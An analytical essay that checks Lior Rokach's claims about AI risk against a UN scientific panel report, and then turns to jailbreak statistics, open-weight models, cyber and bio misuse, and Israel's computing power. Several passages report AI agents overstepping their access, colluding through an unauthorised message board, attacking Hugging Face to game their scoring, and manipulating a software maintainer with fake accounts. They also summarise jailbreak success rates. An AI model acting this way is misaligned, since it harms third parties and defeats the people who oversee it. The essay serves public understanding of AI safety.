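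Models can also make the dangerous mistake of treating reality as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which covers AISI's investigation of its July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation. They saw similar results in models from other companies. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. That advice weakens the case for dismissing the blackmail test as fiction.

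### The panel's finding and the incidents of July 2026

The panel says in the summary of its preliminary report that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking", and in a later chapter it calls them "underdeveloped". It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. These are the panel's collective findings, not statements by Rokach.

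The panel also found that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability. Article 14 has the same gap. For example, a hospital can check whether a pharmacist was present when an agent placed an order, but it has no agreed way to measure whether she could have caught a mistake or how much of the damage she could have undone.

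The report's evidence ran only to May 2026, as co-chair Maria Ressa said at the launch. Within two weeks, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked.

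No outsider had asked the agents to attack anyone, so by Rokach's definitions the incident began as a safety failure, though for Hugging Face it was a security breach. Access limits failed when agents in separate environments found a way to communicate and then to reach another company's systems. Monitoring did not stop the activity promptly. METR dates the message board to 8 July and the start of the attack to 11 July, and says the attack wound down on 12 July after many agents' runs had ended.

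The investigators cannot say which safeguard should have worked, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The public depends on the company's own account for that. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company investigated why existing safeguards failed, and that the main model involved was an internal research prototype not intended for release. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to such restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. The objection is a good one, because incident reporting is much less useful as a control if the company involved decides which questions outsiders may ask.

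The agents in the incident were working on hacking tasks, and the main model was an unusually persistent prototype, so the incident doesn't show that ordinary chatbots are about to break into other companies. But it does support the panel's finding, and it happened at a company with far more money and expertise than most organisations that will use agents. AISI's later work also supports the finding. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

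After the summer's incidents, the companies quickly locked down their systems. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Ritika Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models' capabilities. If that is right, stricter access limits are a temporary measure and don't replace monitoring.

### Whether AI will "inevitably" manipulate people

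In the op-ed, Rokach goes further than the panel by claiming that as AI systems develop self-preservation capabilities in order to complete their tasks, they "will inevitably learn to manipulate humans to maintain their power". His reasoning seems to be that an agent cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off, so a capable planner will treat shutdown as an obstacle and try to influence the people who could order it.

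The best evidence for part of this claim comes from AISI's July tests, which involved a real person instead of a fictional executive. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi and colleagues later found, in simulated versions of the test, that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so lack of information evidently doesn't fully explain its behavior.

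So models can manipulate people without being told to. There is less evidence for the rest of Rokach's sentence. Mythos 5 was trying to complete a hacking exercise, and the published accounts do not describe an attempt to avoid shutdown or keep power. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), with the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models switched off. That rate is far too high, but most runs had no such actions. In the Hugging Face case, Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried to fool the scoring software. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

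The word "inevitably" also implies that nothing developers do will make a difference. They might train agents to accept being stopped as a normal end to a task, or give them short tasks in which staying switched on gains them little. The panel's evidence on persuasion suggests that such choices matter. The panel reports that training after a model's initial learning phase can make it up to 51% more persuasive, and that prompting can add a further 27%. Those figures concern chatbots that people had set up to persuade, so they don't show what an autonomous agent will do. But if training can strengthen a tendency that much, it is reasonable to expect that other training could weaken it. Rokach would also have less reason to work on a control system to prevent manipulation if he thought it inevitable.

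Later in the op-ed he writes that AI lacks consciousness, self-awareness or "an internal drive to initiate novel ideas". This need not contradict what he wrote earlier. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely, not because it feels attached to the piece. An agent could resist shutdown in the same way, with no drive beyond the task it was given, so the lack of an inner drive is little reassurance about control.

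Rokach also wrote in April that AI is good at blending existing ideas but struggles to create entirely new concepts without human intervention. That claim is a poor guide for anyone planning controls. The United Nations report describes rapid progress on difficult problems, with the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rising from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Test scores don't measure originality, but the report also describes models that found previously unknown software flaws on their own. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who designs a control system therefore has to assume that a model may find a method nobody has thought of, which a list of forbidden actions based on past failures won't include.

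### The dispute over alarm

People disagree about how strongly to speak about such risks, and members of the panel have taken a public position on the question. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, said the people building AI thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. An engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind in July said it might already be too late to prevent AI from wiping out humanity.

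The news agency AFP asked panel members about these statements at an event in New York on 21 September. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026)). Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, complained that people talk about AI risk as if either everyone will die or nothing much matters. Barral's employer has an obvious interest in calmer language, but Ressa has no such tie and has long criticised technology companies.

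Neither Coxon nor the engineer appears to have answered the panel members directly. Their side's main argument is that waiting for firm evidence is also a risk, and the panel makes the same argument. Its report says that by the time governments have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act, and that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Ressa had told reporters at the United Nations in July that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists had to agree on it. Some people closer to the incidents are more alarmed. Some weeks before the New York event, one of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

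Yoshua Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, took a position between the two. He distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can "plausibly extrapolate", which experts still disagree about. He asked for a rational discussion that covers both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. This is a better standard than a general rule against frightening language, because a frightening statement may be true. By Bengio's standard, Rokach was justified in reporting that models had blackmailed fictional employees in a test. But his prediction that they will inevitably manipulate people to keep power is an extrapolation, and he should have presented it as one.

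## Chatbot guardrails and deliberate misuse

Rokach told JNS that people can very easily work around guardrails. The remark concerns people who want to do harm and need a model's help, whereas no outsider directed the AI agents that caused the incidents of July 2026. He didn't say which guardrails he meant. Developers normally combine several kinds, and some have improved much more than others.

### What guardrails are made of

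Developers begin by rewarding the model for declining harmful requests until it refuses similar ones without further instruction. This stops people who simply ask for help with a crime. But refusal is only a learned tendency, and developers also train the model to do what users ask. A jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to break its developer's rules, often exploits the conflict between these two kinds of training.

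Filters are separate programs that check a user's message before the model receives it, or the answer before the user sees it. They are meant to catch what refusal training misses. A developer may build a filter for one subject only, such as biological weapons, and leave other subjects with less protection.

Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time. One question about a poison may come from a student, but fifty reworded versions of a refused question suggest deliberate misuse. The developer can then ban the user, who may open a new account or move to another company's model.

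Restricted release means giving a model only to chosen organisations. It is meant for models with abilities so dangerous that the developer doesn't trust the other guardrails to contain them, but it shuts out many people with good reasons to use the model.

Every guardrail can also block people it shouldn't. A hospital pharmacist setting a safety limit may ask what dose of warfarin is fatal, and a refusal doesn't help her patients. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, so that a model can't come top by refusing everything. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement.

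### Which safeguards have become harder to defeat

The most thorough official assessment from 2025 is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December (British government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The institute's testers posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, in every system they tested. Rokach was therefore right that people could get round the guardrails.

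Whether safeguards were "very easy" to defeat depended on the system and the subject. When AISI compared two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second one's. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

That comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI saw much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available attacks worked on some very recent systems, and jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology. AISI suggests that developers can more easily block a subject that has few legitimate uses. This may be why hacking is harder to guard against, since a company testing its own network asks many of the same questions as someone trying to break into it.

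More capable models were not reliably better protected either. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The developer's effort and spending seemed to matter much more.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, supports the same conclusion. Its July 2026 tests compared four leading models under identical conditions, measuring what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attempts, but the testers broke those on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. Of the three products Rokach had named four months earlier, only Gemini clearly fitted his description in this test.

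A model that withstood FAR.AI's testers may still fail against someone with more time or skill. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, which includes only defences that some developers already use. Companies with weaker safeguards could therefore improve a good deal without waiting for new research.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, has figures for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The table shows its results for two models from November 2026, with a calculation for repeated attempts.

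| Model and subject | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical weapons | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological weapons | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical weapons | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological weapons | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

The last two columns assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. In practice, an approach that has failed once will often fail again, while a skilled attacker learns from failure. Still, the calculation shows why account monitoring is needed in addition to refusals and filters. If OpenAI closed an account after ten suspicious attempts, the attacker's chance of getting help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 25% instead of 95%, at least until he opened another account.

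Gray Swan also held a public contest in November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and about three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% per attempt against the best-protected model to 11.4% against the weakest. Defeating a well-protected model is therefore not easy for most people. But an expert who succeeds can share the method, which makes it easy for everyone else until the developer fixes the weakness.

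### Rokach's own study and the companies' replies

Rokach probably had his 2025 study with Michael Fire in mind when he spoke to JNS. The researchers found that one universal jailbreak got every chatbot they tested to give illegal or dangerous information. The study drew press coverage that May. In *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’*, Abdullahi (2025) also reported a weak response from technology companies.

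According to Ben-Gurion University, the researchers want companies to filter training data more strictly, strengthen protection against harmful prompts and answers, and develop "machine unlearning", which removes knowledge from a model after training. They also want clear standards for independent oversight. According to the university's later article, oversight should be mandatory, with independent testing like that in other high-risk industries.

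Filtering and unlearning are appealing because a jailbreak cannot extract dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. But Rokach has pointed out that models can now "connect the dots" and produce new harmful content from harmless fragments, so deleting the dangerous documents may not be enough. AISI describes early evidence that leaving out certain data can prevent harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, though it is unclear how well this works in practice. The case for independent testing is stronger, because FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found large differences between products that seem similar to ordinary users.

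The researchers reported their findings to the companies. One major company never replied, and others dismissed the jailbreak as marginal or not critical. The researchers said most companies treated such problems as minor compared with privacy breaches or software bugs.

The companies could argue that a forbidden answer isn't necessarily useful. AISI likewise notes that its own tests do not show whether a model's information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. This uncertainty is a reason to find out how serious a jailbreak is rather than assume it is harmless. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The 2025 jailbreak would presumably rate high for breadth,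 since it worked on several companies' models, but it is harder to judge how much it added to what a criminal could already do.

### Why open-weight models are a separate problem

Most guardrails depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer cannot filter the conversation or ban the user. They can also cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing. If the developer later discovers a weakness, it can publish a safer version, but it cannot repair or recall the copies people already have.

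The panel's report for the United Nations describes a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models, which stay on the developer's computers.

In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested, including terrorism. This result is the clearest support for Rokach's warning about terrorism, though DeepSeek is not among the products he named. Although the model complied, the tests do not show that anyone used its help to carry out an attack.

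Comparisons across many models also favour closed ones. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst on a new tracker of how models behave as agents. The Artificial Analysis index tests open-weight models without outside filters, which puts them at a disadvantage against closed models tested as their companies run them. This is a fair test of deliberate misuse, because a determined attacker would also leave out the filters, but it is less fair for an open-weight model that a hospital runs behind good filters.

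Open-weight models are also catching up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Guardrails on a closed model therefore protect the public from a given ability for a limited time, after which a model without effective guardrails may have it too.

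The delay can still be valuable. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can use it in practice. Defenders can use that time to repair software or tighten other controls, so a guardrail that experts can eventually defeat is still worth having if it holds for long enough.

The panel sees benefits as well as dangers in open-weight models. Outsiders can inspect them, developers in poorer countries have adapted them for farming and medical imaging, and small countries can use them to gain access to advanced AI. The panel notes that researchers consistently call for rigorous safety tests before publication. Testing beforehand matters more for these models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot withdraw a published model if a later test goes badly.

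### Mythos and restricted release

The panel uses Anthropic's Mythos model to explain misuse in cyberattacks. A model that can find software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Within a few weeks of testing in spring 2026, advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

Besides the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the panel describes a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which is widely used to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty code 5 million times without detecting the flaw. In another case, a model used publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most servers, to produce reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine.

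Defenders gained from advanced models, which helped Mozilla's developers fix 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but that understates the increase, since 423 is 14 to 21 times the earlier monthly figure.

Developers restricted these models to selected organisations. This gives those organisations time to repair their software before attackers have a comparable tool, but a hospital or small country outside the group has to wait for others to share what they find. The panel notes that companies set their own thresholds for restricting a model, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. It also sees the restriction as a sign that AI capabilities are spread unevenly across the world economy.

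The head start may not last long. If the gap of four to seven months also applied to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would have arrived between August and November. This estimate is rough because Mythos may have been further ahead than the models AISI compared.

Other companies have also made progress. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range AISI had built, a simulated network in which a model has to complete a long series of steps. In AISI's 2025 report, models still struggled with the later steps of an earlier range. Success on a range shows a model's abilities but doesn't measure how far its guardrails would let a criminal use them. It does mean that more now depends on those guardrails, and that one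 company cannot contain the capability by withholding its model.

### More than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded software vulnerabilities for the year by 13 November 2026. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

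VulnCheck credited only 442 of the year's vulnerabilities, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Many other researchers and companies found the rest, often with their own AI tools. The figures support Rokach's statement in The Jerusalem Post that AI agents can uncover software vulnerabilities, and suggest that this ability has spread far beyond one restricted model.

The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities mostly reflects defenders' work. A vulnerability normally becomes public because someone reported it, whereas a criminal who finds one has every reason to keep it secret. The count therefore doesn't show that guardrails have failed.

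Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck says this share has stayed stable. But the number of recorded vulnerabilities has doubled. If the share was the same in 2025, attackers exploited about 670 of that year's vulnerabilities and about 1,400 of those recorded by mid-November 2026. Google's figures suggest a similar rise. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that the number of exploitations grew by almost 100%.

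Security researchers disagree somewhat about whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher as saying that AI has so far helped people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The two views are compatible if defenders have gained more but attackers have gained too.

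Neither the total nor the 1.4% measures how many attackers used AI, or how many of them had to get past a guardrail first. The figures also leave out fraud and impersonation, which Rokach counts as security risks but which often need no software flaw. And they count every vulnerability equally, although one exploited flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than hundreds in obscure ones. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) therefore advises security teams to consider which flaws attackers are exploiting, which of their own systems are exposed and what an attack would cost them.

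In some attacks, the user is the victim rather than the person guardrails are usually meant to stop. The panel reports that attackers tricked widely used AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Banning the user would not stop such an attack. Rokach had already warned that agents may become "unwitting accomplices to criminal activity".

### Biological weapons

Rokach used his strongest language in the op-ed for the "terrifying prospect" of someone developing untraceable biological weapons. As evidence, he wrote that leading models have matched or outperformed human experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

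AISI's results support the evidence he gave. Every leading model it tested in 2025 outperformed human experts at troubleshooting experiments, and the best scored almost 90% higher. In another study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for work with viruses. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet. AISI also reports that novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, so the benefit extends to practical work.

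Developing a weapon would take much more than solving one problem or writing one plan, and models in the same tests still struggled to complete a longer biological design task. AISI's results also don't show whether investigators could trace a weapon. Rokach gave no source for the word "untraceable".

The panel is more cautious than Rokach. Like him, it accepts that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for biological weapons, but it declines to estimate by how much. It says that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic, "remain poorly understood". It does not cover military aspects, which are outside its mandate.

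A poorly understood risk can still be large. When the report came out, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. There is a good case for strict guardrails in the meantime, because few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous information. Developers have made some of their clearest progress on safeguards against biological misuse, the kind that alarms Rokach most. His description of guardrails as very easy to work around is therefore least accurate for biological misuse of the best-protected closed models.

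## Israel's access to computing power

In both the interview and the op-ed, Rokach said that Israel has exceptional people in AI but is too small to compete with the United States and China for computing power. On 30 November 2026, the American chip designer Nvidia announced that four companies would install more than 200,000 of its AI chips in Israel, which may increase the country's current stock about 20-fold. The expansion only partly weakens his claim, but it suggests that size is just one of several obstacles.

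### What training, running and testing require

Training a model takes the most compute. By a common rule of thumb, it takes six calculations per parameter (a value the model adjusts as it learns) for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A medium-sized model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. If one advanced chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 1,000 chips would train the model in about 69 days, and 16 chips in about 12 years. In theory, 100,000 chips would take 17 hours, but passing data between chips makes training somewhat slower in practice.

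Running a finished model takes very little compute per answer, but a popular service produces millions of answers, and AI agents use more compute than chatbots because they work through long tasks. Companies can spread this work over many data centres or rent capacity abroad, so a country can use models without owning nearly as much compute as it would need to train them. It then depends on foreign suppliers for price and continued access.

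Testing usually takes much less computing power than training, because the tester puts questions to a model that already exists. If the tester reaches the model over the internet, it runs on the developer's chips. But tests of agents can involve thousands of long runs, and studying a model's inner workings requires a copy of the model and chips to run it on.

### The distribution of compute

The UN panel's report compares where the 500 largest known AI computing clusters were in 2025 with where that year's notable models came from. The last column is calculated from the report's figures.

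| | Share of compute | Notable models | Share of notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 59 | 55% |
| China | 15% | 35 | 33% |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 13 | 12% |

China had a fifth as much compute as the United States but produced more than half as many notable models. This gives some support to Rokach's hope that skilled people can partly make up for scarce chips. But the evidence is weak, because the count treats all notable models alike, however capable they are. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and a list of known clusters may miss some in China.

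A country that buys the same amount of computing power every quarter gets a shrinking share of new compute as the rest of the world buys more. For example, if the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grew 2.5-fold a year, a country that bought 1% of it this quarter and the same amount every quarter afterwards would have a 0.4% share after one year and 0.16% after two. Its share of all the compute in use would fall more slowly at first, because its earlier purchases would still count. A country that spent a constant amount of money would also do somewhat better, since newer chips do more work for the price. To keep its 1% share of new compute, the country would have to buy 2.5 times as much each year as it did the year before.

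### What Israel has and what it plans

The state itself provides little computing power. In January 2026 the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds technology research, opened applications for time on a national supercomputer. The agency will allocate 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a discount over the coming years, 70% to technology companies and 30% to research groups, according to its *Access to National Supercomputer is Open, Offering Discounted Nvidia B200 GPUs Accelerators* (2026). Companies must apply for at least 16 chips and academics for at least 8, for one to six months. Even if all 300 research chips were available at once, no more than 37 groups could use them at a time.

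The Israel Innovation Authority says the national supercomputer programme will let Israelis train large models without relying on foreign infrastructure. The machines are in Israel, but a Dutch company, Nebius, operates them and the chips are American. The project will cost over NIS 500 million, of which the government is paying NIS 160 million (the Israel Innovation Authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer*).

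The government's ambitions are much larger. It announced a national AI plan in June 2026, and in September Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel would be "the third AI power" within five years, according to Dominican Republic Post's *How Israel is fast-tracking data centres in bid to become ‘AI superpower’* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article. Erez Askal, who heads the government's AI work, said in July that he was lobbying TSMC, Samsung and Intel to consider making 2-nanometre chips in Israel. TechNews' *向台積電、三星招手建 2 奈米廠，以色列豪語打造「10 萬顆 GPU」巨型算力中心* (2026) also reports plans for a computing centre with 100,000 chips. The Jerusalem Post's August analysis, *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*, raised doubts about the national plan's budget and infrastructure.

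Private companies are adding most of the capacity. Nvidia says its four partners, Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI, will bring their chips into use in phases through 2030. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) estimates that the deals are worth $25 billion to $30 billion. All Israel News reports that Nvidia is also planning its own data centre at Mevo Carmel, near its Israeli headquarters. Some of the projects in the table may overlap.

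| Project | Capacity or cost | Date | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| National supercomputer | 1,000 B200 chips | Open since January 2026 | Israeli companies and researchers |
| SDS data centre, Beit Yehoshua | 4,000 Blackwell chips | Operating | Customers of SDS |
| Nvidia data centre, Mevo Carmel | About $1.5 billion | Under construction | Nvidia only |
| Ofek data centre, near Ashdod | 130 MW, later 200 MW | Second half of 2029 | Commercial customers, with a cable to Europe |
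| Nvidia's four partners | More than 200,000 chips, about 450–500 MW | In phases through 2030 | Cloud customers, Israeli and foreign |

If world sales grow 2.5-fold a year, as in the example above, they will be about 39 times as large after four years (2.5⁴). Israel's estimated 20-fold increase is in the number of chips, not in calculations, so Israel would roughly keep pace if each new chip did twice the work of those it has now. On these assumptions, the expansion would preserve Israel's share of the world's compute without raising it much. Colossus 2, a single AI data centre in the United States, is planned at about a gigawatt, roughly twice the whole Nvidia programme in Israel.

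Israelis will not have priority access to all these chips. SDS leases capacity to Google and Microsoft, and Nebius's customers include Microsoft and Meta as well as the Israel Innovation Authority. Chips run for American customers add to Israel's total computing power but don't give a university in Beersheba any more of it. Nvidia says that Israeli start-ups and researchers will benefit, which is plausible, but its announcement does not reserve a share for them.

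### The electricity grid

For new data centres, electricity is now at least as hard to get as chips. In July 2026 Israel's Electricity Authority, which regulates the grid, stopped considering new connections for large data centres after developers had asked for 27 gigawatts. The country uses about 9 gigawatts on average and has never used more than about 17 (Israelinfo's *Израиль хочет стать державой искусственного интеллекта. Хватит ли стране электричества?*, 5 December). The regulator suspects some developers wanted to reserve capacity before they had chips or customers. One company, Mega DC, asked for about 12 of the 27 gigawatts (Globes' *Data centers construction will resume under strict conditions* (2026)).

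In October the authority's council settled on a limit of 200 MW for each new data centre and 1,300 MW for all of them together. It reserved 300 MW for domestic use and left the rest open to companies that sell computing power abroad, as NEWSru.co.il's *Управление электроэнергии определилось с лимитами на подключение дата-центров в Израиле* (2026) reports. Developers would have to put up a guarantee of NIS 2 million per megawatt, so a data centre of maximum size would need a guarantee of NIS 400 million before it opened. The limits are still part of draft rules, and public consultation on them ended on 1 December. The freeze runs out on 7 December, and the authority may extend it if the rules are still unapproved.

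Some projects can continue despite the freeze, because developers already had approval for more than a gigawatt. But Israelinfo reports that a data centre takes two to four years to build, while the power stations and lines to supply it take five to twelve. The first of six new gas-fired power stations with secure funding will not start operating until 2029. Under the draft rules, data centres could use up to 20% of Israel's electricity in seven years.

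The national AI directorate has concluded that Israel needs no more than 2 gigawatts of data centres. The capacity approved earlier and the new limit total slightly more than that, so the directorate evidently considers the draft limits roughly enough. It was judging Israel's own needs, not what Israel would need to compete with the United States.

### American control over chips

Israel also depends on decisions in Washington, because American export rules cover Nvidia's chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. It exempted 18 close allies, but not Israel. Without a special arrangement, Israel could have imported roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time through 2027. In May 2025, before the caps took effect, the Trump administration said it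 would rescind the rule.

Nvidia's current plan for Israel involves about four times that number of chips, and newer ones, so a change in American policy can matter as much as anything Israel does. Israel has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries formed in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI. Membership is a sign of good relations but doesn't guarantee any country a particular number of chips. The panel warns of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", and it expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models as well.

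### Whether smallness is the obstacle

Rokach told JNS that only large countries have massive computing resources, but most large countries lack them too. In the panel's figures, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria are all in the "rest of the world", which had 10% of the compute. Some smaller countries are also building quickly. Globes compares Israel's prospects with those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirates' population is not much larger than Israel's. Nvidia (2026) announced plans with Australian companies for up to 2 gigawatts by 2027. That is about four times the size of its Israeli programme, while Australia has less than three times Israel's population.

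Small places can hold positions that the superpowers depend on. The panel notes that at several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI, a single company has 80% or more of the world market. Its examples include the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures those chips. Israel has a similar but smaller position through Mellanox, the networking company that Nvidia bought in 2020 for nearly $7 billion. According to Dominican Republic Post, the business built around Mellanox brought in more than $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia employs 6,000 people in Israel, where it has its largest research and development operation outside the United States.

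A country's size matters for training frontier models, because a data centre like Colossus 2 would use more than a tenth of Israel's average electricity demand but well under 1% of America's. Israel could not build several of them without rebuilding its grid, and the 200 MW limit would rule out even one. Rokach was right if he meant that Israel cannot match the superpowers in training the largest models, and the Nvidia deal doesn't change that.

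Israel's small size doesn't explain why its researchers have so little compute. The 300 MW reserved for domestic use could power about 125,000 chips, if each needs about as much electricity as those in the Nvidia programme, but the state plans to allocate only 1,000. Its NIS 160 million (about $50 million) for the supercomputer is one five-hundredth of the lower estimate for the Nvidia deals. The government could afford to buy its researchers much more computing time without trying to rival the United States.

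Israel is also better placed than most countries. The panel cites a finding by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Israel has a strategy, however fragmented, and a national supercomputer. The Israel Innovation Authority cites a Stanford publication that ranks Israel among the top five countries for founding and funding AI companies. Rokach compares Israel with the two countries that hold 90% of the compute, and almost any other country would also fall far short of them.

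### What the proposed remedies can supply

In The Jerusalem Post, Rokach proposes heavy investment in AI education as a remedy. He welcomes a new accelerated track for undergraduate degrees and cites as an example his own university's two AI institutes, which have about 30 faculty members between them. His university would presumably benefit from this investment. The Israel Innovation Authority has begun programmes to retrain people with advanced degrees and to bring AI experts from abroad.

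Education can train engineers to get more from each chip, regulators to understand what companies tell them, and people to test models, but it is slow and cannot supply the chips themselves. At the rate assumed above, the compute sold each quarter would grow almost 16-fold during a three-year degree. Graduates may also leave for places with better equipment. The panel lists the loss of talent among the risks for countries without their own AI infrastructure, so education may need some investment in compute to succeed.

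The panel discusses several other remedies but, as its mandate requires, recommends none. One is for countries to pool compute, money, data, energy and talent, because developing AI has become too large an effort for most of them to undertake alone. Pooling could make possible a training run that no single member could carry out. But even if every country outside the United States and China contributed all its large clusters, the pool would hold less than a seventh of the American total. Governments also don't control most of those machines, and they would have to agree on whose model to train.

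The United Nations Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which the panel says may help to finance such efforts. A fund can pay for equipment, training and data in languages that companies neglect, but it cannot create electricity or easily get chips sooner, since Nvidia typically sells them two years ahead. Israel would also be an odd recipient because most countries are much worse off.

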